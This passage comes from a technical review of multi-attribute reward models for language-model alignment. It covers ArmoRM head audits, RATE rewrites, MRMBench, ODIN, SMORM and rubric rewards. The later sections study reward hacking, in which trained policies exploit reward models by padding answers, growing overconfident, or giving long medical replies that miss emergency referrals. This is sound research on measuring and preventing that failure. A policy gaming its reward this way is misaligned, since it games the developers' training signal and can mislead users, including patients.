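He et al. also tested MOC on "unseen preferences", meaning new weights for the same objectives. MOC put the outcomes in the right order for all four groups of random weights. Training had included both extremes and nine settings between them, so this tests interpolation.

Steering a model towards an objective that was absent from training is harder. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences derived from pairs of ArmoRM's attribute scores. They then measured five ArmoRM scores on 128 prompts. Training had included correctness and helpfulness, but not honesty, coherence or a score labelled "ArmoRM". Methods that optimise for the worst case among preferences similar to the training data did better than ordinary DPO on the three new scores.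 Sahu and Wells show these results only in a chart, without numerical values.

This experiment measures side effects rather than steering, because the trained policy doesn't take weights as input. The new objectives are also closely related to the old ones. All the heads share one backbone, helpful answers are usually coherent, and the "ArmoRM" score is apparently the overall score, which includes the attributes used in training.

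Lee and colleagues came closer to testing steering on a new objective. They used two pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness. They took a policy trained on one pair and changed only the text at the start of the prompt to name the other pair, so only one objective was new each time. The policy's scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts. The policy had learned something general about following stated weights, but the result doesn't show that it could balance two unfamiliar objectives.

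## Testing whether attribute scores mean what their labels say

Raising an attribute's weight has the intended effect only if the attribute's score measures what its name suggests. Wang and colleagues argue that ArmoRM's separate scores let people check whether the model judges answers as humans do, but they tested only the overall score. "Interpretable" can refer to at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

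| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Do the attribute contributions add up to the final score? | Recompute the final score from its parts |
| Validity | Does each score follow its named quality? | Compare it with independent ratings of that quality on new answers |
| Distinctness | Do the scores carry different information? | Correlate score differences between answers to the same prompt, and check that each head predicts its own attribute better than the other heads do |
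| Isolation | Does changing one quality change only its own score? | Edit answers to change that quality alone, and record every score |

A linear multi-head model with a weighted sum is exact by construction, but it need not have any of the other properties. If a developer swapped the names of the safety and verbosity heads and changed nothing else, both labels would be wrong, but every final score would stay the same and the sum would still be exact. SARM, the sparse-autoencoder reward model by Zhang and colleagues, is exact in the same way, and its feature names need the same checking.

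*Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the documentation page by Wang, Xiong and colleagues for the downloadable model, includes code confirming that the weighted scores add up to the final score to within 0.001. The code then prints the three coefficients largest in absolute value for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful": code complexity (0.199), verbosity (−0.109) and instruction following (0.079).

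The arithmetic is correct but explains little because the question has nothing to do with code. The code-complexity head was trained only on programming answers, so it is unclear what its score means for a list of adjectives.

### An audit of ArmoRM's heads

In an informal audit published online in 2026, ArmoRM scored 1,600 answers from 800 HH-RLHF preference pairs, and the author computed the correlation between every two of the model's 19 heads. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had correlations stronger than 0.7. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.943, and complexity and verbosity at 0.773. The author concluded that developers can't control the heads independently.

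Some of the audit's labels are wrong. It reports results for heads named engagement, relevance and depth, but Wang and colleagues list 19 heads and none has those names. The audit's correlation of 0.863 between "safety" and "honesty" may therefore be between two other attributes. The results for the five HelpSteer attributes are more credible, because ArmoRM has heads for all five and those heads are its first five outputs.

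The author also tested validity on HelpSteer2, using pairs of answers whose human ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one point on each of the others. The verbosity head scored the wordier answer higher in 95% of 200 pairs. The complexity head ranked 86% of its pairs correctly, but there were only 35 pairs. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads ranked only 65% to 67% of their pairs correctly.

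Those three low figures may understate the heads' validity. Helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly always move together in HelpSteer2, so pairs where only one changes sharply are more likely than usual to contain a rating mistake.

The verbosity and complexity results also count against the author's conclusion about control. The two heads' scores have a correlation of 0.773, yet each head detects its own attribute well when the other attribute is held roughly constant. A high correlation means that two scores rarely diverge in one sample of answers, but they may still be able to. The author also pooled answers to different prompts. Some prompts call for answers that are both long and complex, which raises the correlation without affecting the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

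The audit's probing results are much weaker evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. For each head, the author trained a probe to predict from ArmoRM's feature vector whether the head's score was above its median. The probes were right 74% to 92% of the time, which the author took as a sign that the model had learned something real for every head.

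But each head's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, so a linear probe given the whole vector could reach 100% accuracy even for a head with random weights. These probes fell short of 100% because the author had first compressed the vector from 4,096 numbers to 50. Their accuracy is therefore not evidence that any head measures the quality it is named after.

### Angles between heads

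The author also found that the heads' weight vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Their scores can still be strongly correlated, because the correlation between two heads with weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the backbone's features. Suppose one head uses only the first feature and another uses only the second. Their weight vectors are at right angles, but if the two features have a correlation of 0.9, so do the two scores. Measuring the angles between heads is therefore not enough to test distinctness.

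If the weight vectors are at right angles, any correlation between the scores must come from the features. The audit's author suggests that the backbone acquired these correlated features in pretraining, but did not test this. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) makes the suggestion plausible, because it compared ten leading open-weight reward models and found that their value biases depended on the language model they were built from. The preference data used to train the backbone could also have contributed.

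The software library *reward-lens* can extract all 19 of ArmoRM's weight vectors and compare their angles. Its published experiments instead compare four directions, one each for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Each direction is the average difference between the feature vectors of better and worse answers. The cosine similarities between these directions range from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 in a scalar Skywork model.

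The scalar model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone would produce the same four directions, so ArmoRM's lower minimum is not a benefit of having 19 heads.

ArmoRM's final score has no single direction to compare with these, because the gate changes the mix of heads from prompt to prompt. For example, the gate might weight two heads 0.8 and 0.2 on one prompt and 0.2 and 0.8 on another. If the heads' weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the two combined directions have a cosine similarity of 0.47, or an angle of about 62 degrees.

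*reward-lens* also shows that a component's direct contribution to a reward can be a poor guide to its causal effect. A scalar reward is exactly the sum of direct contributions from the components in each layer of the network. For one pair of answers in the Skywork model, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points. But replacing its output with the one it produced for the rejected answer barely changed the reward. The same replacement in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31 points, because every later layer depends on it.

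Over three pairs of answers, the average rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. This sample is small, but the same caution applies to a sum over attributes, because it shows how much each score contributed to the total, not how the total would change if the answer were different.

### Rewriting answers twice

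To find out what would happen if the answer were different, a researcher has to change it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define an attribute's effect on a reward $R$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)]$$

where $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two versions of an answer to prompt $x$ that differ only in whether they have the attribute. The naive alternative is to take a set of existing answers and subtract the average reward of those without the attribute from the average reward of those with it. If the helpful answers in the set also tend to be longer, that difference includes the effect of length.

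A language model can produce the second version by rewriting the first, but it usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typing errors even when told to change only one attribute. RATE therefore rewrites every answer twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it, and compares the two rewrites. Both contain the side effects of rewriting, which should cancel on average.

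In one test, Reber and colleagues used film reviews and an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Typing errors | Many | None | None |
| Reward | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero.

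They also estimated how much helpfulness affects ArmoRM's overall score, using 5,148 HelpSteer answers. They resampled the data so that helpful answers were increasingly likely to be complex too. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate rose even though the reward model had not changed, while RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant.

For several leading reward models, RATE's estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the naive estimates, while its estimates for sentiment were larger. Reber and colleagues show these results in a chart without numerical values, but they print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter. These scores are enough to calculate the effect of length in three ways.

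| Method | Estimated effect of length on ArmoRM's score |
|---|---|
| Naive comparison of the originals | 0.014 |
| Original against first rewrite | 0.019 |
| First rewrite against second rewrite (RATE) | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to establish the size of the gap, and the naive figure is especially noisy.

Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. Their method, RATE, instructs GPT-4o to change only the length of a response, so it estimates the effect of extra words without extra content. A policy can still raise its reward by adding details, and PPO experiments by Singhal and colleagues show that the resulting answers can be much longer.

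RATE assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's own effect. The first assumption can fail when an attribute doesn't suit the text. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative again, the result asked about folding them so that they're "annoyingly the same size". Researchers therefore need to read a sample of the rewrites. Rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for two rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

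Reber and colleagues measured effects on overall scores. To test isolation, a developer would record every head's score for each rewrite. The figures in this invented example are in standard deviations of each score.

| Change to the answer | Helpfulness score | Correctness score | Verbosity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a factual error | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Add padding | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 |

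A factual error makes an answer less helpful, so the −0.8 is reasonable, but the +0.5 is a fault because padding doesn't help the user. Strict isolation is therefore the wrong standard for attributes whose definitions overlap, and the developer should decide in advance which scores should move.

### Probing for six qualities

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, offer a test that also works on scalar reward models. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six probing tasks, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the others from HelpSteer. For each task, they freeze the reward model, train a linear classifier on its feature vectors for about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers, and test the classifier on about 1,000 more.

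The easy version has two labels per attribute, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. The table gives accuracy on the easy version for five of the reward models. FsfairX is the scalar model whose backbone ArmoRM uses, and QRM is a multi-attribute model.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
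| GPM, 8 billion | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| QRM, 8 billion | 86.5 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 79.9 |
| FsfairX, 8 billion | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 |
| Eurus, 7 billion | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Gemma, 2 billion | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

No model ranked near the top on all six attributes. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models have difficulty capturing several dimensions of preference at once. They suggest that the training data may concentrate on some dimensions, or that current training methods may not balance the dimensions well.

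The figures are weaker evidence for this than the rankings suggest. Except for harmlessness, the scores in each column are close together, and each score has a standard error of around one point because it is based on about 1,000 test answers. Five different models also scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the classifiers almost always predicted it. The same effect could explain why RM-Gemma scores high on everything except harmlessness. A developer could check this by comparing each score with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

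A problem with the classifier can also cause a low score. On the three-label version, RM-Gemma reached 21.5% on coherence, while random guessing would give about 33%.

MRMBench tests whether a reward model's features contain information about an attribute, not whether the head named for that attribute uses it. The researchers train a new classifier for each task and ignore the model's own heads, so swapping the names of two heads would not change the model's scores. A good score shows that a linear head could predict the attribute, which makes the benchmark more useful for choosing a backbone than for checking labels.

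Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each one to train a policy with PPO. For every attribute, accuracy on the hard version correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. However, the ten models differed only in their base model and in their amount of preference data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data could have improved both accuracy and win rate for reasons other than better measurement of an attribute.

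### What correlated scores can still show

Real qualities often go together, so a high correlation between two scores is not in itself a fault. Zhang and colleagues build this into their theory, and they also assume that errors in the overall labels and the attribute labels are positively correlated. If errors are independent of true quality, the covariance between an overall label $g_0$ and an attribute label $g_k$ is

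$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_0, g_k) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_0^*, r_k^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_k)$$

where $r^*$ is true quality and $\varepsilon$ is labelling error. The first term on the right is a real relationship between qualities, while the second can come from a rater's halo effect. A head trained on these labels can learn both.

Correlated scores can still help diagnose a particular failure. Suppose helpfulness and correctness scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Answers one standard deviation above average on helpfulness should then average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on correctness, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Fewer than one in a thousand of these answers would score 0.5 standard deviations or more below the mean on correctness. A developer who found one would have good reason to check it for factual errors.

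A gap between an answer's helpfulness and correctness scores is useful for diagnosis only if it reflects a real difference in quality and not an error in one of the heads. To test this, the developer can take the 100 answers with the largest gaps and 100 with similar overall scores but no gap, and have people check all 200 for factual errors without seeing the scores. If errors are much more common in the first group, the correctness score is useful for diagnosis even though it correlates highly with helpfulness.

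Wang and colleagues found some evidence that information about attributes can help in this way. They grouped labelled answers by attribute and label and found the centre of each group in the reward model's feature space. During PPO training, they then skipped any answer whose features were far from every centre, because they considered its reward less trustworthy. The policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, versus about 57% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random. Each win rate comes from a single training run.

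Attribute scores need to match their labels more closely for steering than for diagnosis. If padding raises the helpfulness score, a user who increases the weight on helpfulness will get more padding, even if large gaps between the scores are a good sign of factual errors.

### A short audit

A developer can test a multi-attribute model's labels in five steps.

1. Match every output to its name in the model's documentation, and recompute a few final scores from their parts.
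2. For each attribute, write down which other scores should move when that quality changes, and in which direction.
3. Take about 200 answers per attribute from prompts like those the model will score in use, and rewrite each one twice. Ask people who can't see the scores to confirm that the two rewrites differ in the intended quality and not in others.
4. Score both rewrites with every head, and divide each average change by the standard deviation of that head's score differences between ordinary answers to the same prompt.
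5. Rewrite some answers without changing any of the qualities, to see how much the scores move through rewording alone.

A head can reasonably pass if its score moves in the right direction in at least 80% of the pairs that test it, and no score that should stay the same moves more than a quarter as much. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a safety head used to block answers should meet a stricter standard. In the informal audit's HelpSteer2 test, which used existing answers instead of rewrites, ArmoRM's verbosity head would have met the 80% requirement with 95%, and its helpfulness head would have failed with 67%.

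## Testing whether several scores resist reward hacking better than one

A head can match its label closely on existing answers and still fail as a training reward, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the head scores too highly. Researchers therefore have to train policies against several scores to find out whether they are harder to exploit than one.

### Arguments for and against

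Suppose a bad answer has a 10% chance of fooling each of five scorers and has to fool all five to succeed. If the scorers' errors are independent, its chance of success is 0.001%. Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to attributes.

In practice, the errors are seldom independent, because the scores often come from one backbone and from ratings by the same people. If each of $k$ scores has an error variance of $s^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

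$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five scores reduces the standard deviation of the error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 4% if they have a correlation of 0.9.

Under a weighted sum, a bad answer can get a high total if one scorer greatly overrates it, so each extra score gives the policy another set of scoring errors to exploit. A sum also lets easy gains on some scores offset a serious failure on another.

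In an early study of this problem, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues combined several simple reward models and found that each was a useful guide only up to a certain score. Correlations between the reward models shifted these limits, so a developer couldn't find them by studying each model separately. They used Lagrange multipliers, as Safe RLHF does for harm, to keep each score within its useful range.

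To compare several scores with one, researchers usually follow Gao and colleagues, optimising against each proxy while tracking a gold score.

### A separate head for length

To stop a policy from exploiting length, a developer can give length its own score and then discard it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this with two heads on one backbone, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two scores learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, and extra loss terms pull the heads apart:

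$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell) + |w_Q^\top w_L|$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, $\ell$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weight vectors of the quality and length heads. Minimising the expression removes the quality score's correlation with length, makes the length score follow length closely, and pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. ArmoRM, by contrast, subtracts verbosity after its heads are trained.

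Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on 22,065 preference pairs, starting from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2% on test pairs, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary scalar model. Splitting the test pairs by length shows that some length preference remained.

| Test pairs | Scalar model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
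| Preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The longer answer was preferred in 66% of pairs. These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the scalar model. The training loss measures the correlation between score and length across answers to many prompts, so this correlation can be near zero even if the model usually favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

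ODIN still produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm, and plotted GPT-4's judgments of their answers against average answer length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best policies beat those trained on the scalar model, even when the scalar model was combined with an explicit length penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths, and they preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

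### SMORM

Zhang and colleagues tested a broader set of attributes with SMORM, which trains a scalar head and several attribute heads on one backbone. The scalar head learns from preference pairs and the attribute heads learn from ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(h_c - h_r)\big) + \lVert W_M^\top h - \mathbf{r}\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected answers, and $w_S$ is the scalar head's weight vector. In the second, $h$ is the feature vector of a rated answer, $\mathbf{r}$ is its list of ratings, and $W_M$ holds the attribute heads' weights. The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets.

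After training, a developer can use the scalar score, the average attribute score or the mean of the two as the reward. If the developer uses only the scalar score, the ratings affect the reward only through the features the backbone learned.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the scalar score might be enough. If $r_s$ is the scalar score and $r_m$ is the average attribute score, then for every answer

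$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The theorem assumes that preference and the attribute ratings, added together, are positively correlated, which makes $c$ positive. A policy that earns a high scalar score would then also have at least a certain average attribute score.

The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 3. Answers with scalar scores of 4 and 2 then have average attribute scores of at least −1 and −2, respectively. The actual averages could be −0.5 and 1, so the answer with the lower scalar score could have the higher average attribute score. The theorem also assumes that the feature vectors have a limited size, and this alone makes the inequality true for any $c$ if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

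The inequality is also about the average of the model's own predictions. It can hold when one attribute is very low, and it still holds when every head scores an answer too highly. The proof treats the features as fixed, so it would apply equally to a scalar head that had not benefited from the attribute ratings.

According to a second theorem, joint training lowers the error of both kinds of head, given enough data. The theorem assumes that the network has enough capacity to fit the pairs and the ratings without bias, which rules out much of the interference that would worry a developer.

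### SMORM under optimisation

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork and then optimised on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, which makes this an out-of-distribution test. They also trained SMORM on HelpSteer2 ratings, but only for answers already in the Skywork data, so it had extra labels but no extra answers.

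The policy and the reward models each had 2 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. Best-of-$n$ selection used up to 405 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. PPO ran without a KL penalty.

The comparison included ODIN and an ordinary scalar model, as well as GRM, a scalar model that also trains on text generation to preserve its features. It also included a scalar model and an attribute model that were trained separately and whose scores the researchers combined.

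| Proxy | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rose | Fell as $n$ grew |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Separately trained pair | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below the scalar model's |
| SMORM | Highest | Highest |

The separately trained pair is the simplest test of whether adding attribute scores helps. It beat GRM and ODIN under both kinds of optimisation but did worse than the ordinary scalar model under best-of-$n$. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the attribute model was a weaker scorer and lowered the combined score.

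SMORM's scalar score did about as well as the mean of its scalar and attribute scores. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the backbone on ratings, not from making the policy satisfy several scores at once.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from ODIN's results that correcting for length alone is not enough. However, they ran PPO without a KL penalty, which Chen and colleagues included in their training objective for ODIN. ODIN might have performed better with that penalty.

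In the in-distribution test, the reward models' 20,000 training pairs and the policy's prompts both came from Unified-Feedback. Under PPO, the scalar model's gold score rose slowly and then fell while its proxy score kept rising. GRM's gold score rose quickly before it fell, and SMORM's rose throughout. Under best-of-$n$ with the 2-billion-parameter reward models, the scalar model's gold score fell as $n$ grew, GRM's levelled off and SMORM's kept rising.

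With 7-billion-parameter reward models, neither the scalar model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking in the out-of-distribution test. SMORM still reached a higher gold score, which at that size reflected better answers from selection or training rather than the prevention of a collapse.

Zhang and colleagues plot the gold scores without giving numerical values. They also had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses to 500 prompts after PPO. In one setting, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on SMORM's scalar score to the one trained on an ordinary scalar model in 75.7% of comparisons, and to the one trained on GRM in 69.5%. They told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers.

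According to SMORM's attribute heads, training on the scalar model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training on SMORM raised all five. This fits the idea that an ordinary scalar model rewards style as if it were quality, but SMORM was scoring a policy trained on its own reward. The increase in verbosity under SMORM also isn't clearly an improvement.

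The gold model is another weakness. In the out-of-distribution test by Zhang and colleagues, it was trained on Unified-Feedback's labels while the proxies were trained on Skywork's, so a falling gold score could partly reflect different preferences in the two datasets. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling the proxies' training data with their gold model, so any disagreement between the two was a proxy error. The gold model used by Zhang and colleagues is also a scalar reward model, so it may share biases with the proxies.

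### SMORM's accuracy

Joint training made both kinds of head more accurate on RewardBench. The models were trained on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings or both.

| Backbone | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads in SMORM | Scalar head alone | Scalar head in SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |

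On Mistral, the attribute heads' gain of 13.9 points came almost entirely from the chat section, which rose from 71.8 to 94.4, and the safety section, which rose from 54.3 to 83.6.

Each SMORM model learned from two datasets and each single-purpose model from one, so the extra data could explain much of the gain. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues also turned HelpSteer2's own ratings into preference pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs and ratings together. Its attribute heads scored 56.8, compared with 51.3 without the pairs. Joint training seems to help even without new data, although both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

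One reason may be that training on preference pairs makes the style scores less noisy. RM-Bench, a benchmark for subtle errors and style bias, includes pairs of answers that share a style but differ in content, so the two answers should get similar complexity scores. The variance of the difference between their complexity scores was 1.29 when the attribute heads were trained alone and 0.11 in SMORM. The variance for helpfulness fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.62, so differences in content had more influence on the total score.

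Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that their 7-billion-parameter model beat NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, but only by 89.0 to 88.8. Their model also had a gating network and was trained on 40,000 preference pairs as well as the HelpSteer2 ratings that NVIDIA used. With the same backbone and training data but equal weights on the attributes, SMORM scored 79.9, so the learned weights seem to account for about nine points.

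In the paper's first version, the table with this comparison also lists the average for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model as 93.7 instead of 92.0, because the numbers in that row are shifted by one column.

### Correcting one bias can worsen another

If a policy can no longer raise its reward by writing longer answers, it may exploit another weakness in the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a scalar Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token and ran each setting with four random seeds.

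| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, which shows that the penalty caused both changes.

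Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to pressure shifting from length to confidence. Hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Brevity could also have a more direct effect, because a policy that learns to write less may leave out caveats and useful reasoning. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

They also prove that a fixed test set can't show whether such a correction will help. In a simplified version of their example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and a developer removes length. If the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the average quality of the best policy changes by

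$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's answers and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 1. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, removing length lowers average quality by 0.5. If longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, it raises average quality by 0.5. The corrected reward model is the same in both cases, so it gets the same score on any fixed set of answers, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

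A fixed test can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between reward and length, measured across answers to different prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt on one benchmark, four of the models now penalised length, and three of those had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

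A survey of 30 works on correcting biases found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed without another replacing it. To show this, the survey recommends optimising against the corrected reward from at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness.

Separate attribute scores can help a developer notice such a shift, but only if one of the attributes covers it. HelpSteer's five attributes include verbosity but not confidence, so a developer watching those scores could see the answers get shorter without seeing the policy become overconfident.

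### Easy criteria can pay for a missed one

A related problem appears with rubric rewards that add up a language model's marks on many small criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GRPO and evaluated it on two measures:

- Coverage is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training.
- Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that the policy did not train on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

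Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy wrote answers about four times as long as the untrained model's. The trained policy's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two judge models compared medical answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model in 66% of cases and the other in 94%.

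The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase also changed the reward by about one point, so the loss of the key advice was hardly detectable.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. If an answer misses the emergency referral but meets the other five of six equally weighted criteria, a plain sum gives it 0.83. With two groups of three, it loses all the points for the group that contains the referral and gets 0.5. Yu and colleagues'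 essential criteria are stricter, since failing one sets the whole reward to zero.

The researchers also changed one part of the training at a time.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
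| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shorter answers and different weights made little difference. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the policy close to the untrained model. Supervised training on example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data alone did not cause the drop.

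When the judge read the same list of criteria but returned one overall score, the resulting policy was better on both measures than the one trained on separately scored criteria. This directly challenges the claim that several scores resist reward hacking better than one. In this experiment, splitting the reward and adding up the parts made it easier to exploit.

Compensation between criteria explains only part of the loss in appropriateness. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, or 38%. With a single group, no criterion could make up for another, yet appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's. Rubrics also tend to reward extra material, and ProRubric's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

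The effect of a weighted sum also depends on the subject. In tests on 200 prompts per subject, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. A language model judged all the answers, so the medical results don't measure clinicians' opinions.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having several scores. SMORM adds rating labels, ODIN adds a penalty on correlation with length, and the rubric experiments compare ways of combining criteria without a trained multi-attribute model. Go and colleagues' compositional models resisted over-optimisation for longer than scalar ones, but they also had far fewer trained parameters. The published results for RewardHackBench, a 2026 benchmark of reward hacking, cover only scalar models, so they don't show whether several scores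 help.

As in a fair test of shared and separate scorers, every reward model should have the same base and training data. A test of robustness would include at least these versions:

- a scalar model trained on preference pairs made from the attribute ratings
- the average of several such scalar models, trained with different random seeds
- attribute heads on a shared backbone, combined in a weighted sum
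- the same attribute heads with minimum requirements
- a scalar head trained alongside attribute heads, as in SMORM, with only the scalar score as the reward

Comparing the attribute heads with an average of several scalar models matters because averaging any set of imperfect scorers can cancel some of their errors. If the average did as well as the attribute heads, the improvement would come from averaging and not from the attributes.

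The researchers would also need to keep the starting policy, prompts and training algorithm the same, and to control how far each policy moves. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty. A reward model with a narrow range of scores could therefore look robust only because its policy has barely changed. Comparing gold scores at equal KL divergence would avoid this problem.

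The gold model should come from a different model family than the proxies, and it should supply the labels for all of them so that different datasets don't create false disagreements. People should also check a sample of answers from each policy for faults the gold model might miss, including faults outside the list of attributes. Repeating the experiment with a second starting policy would show whether the ranking of the reward models depends on the starting policy.
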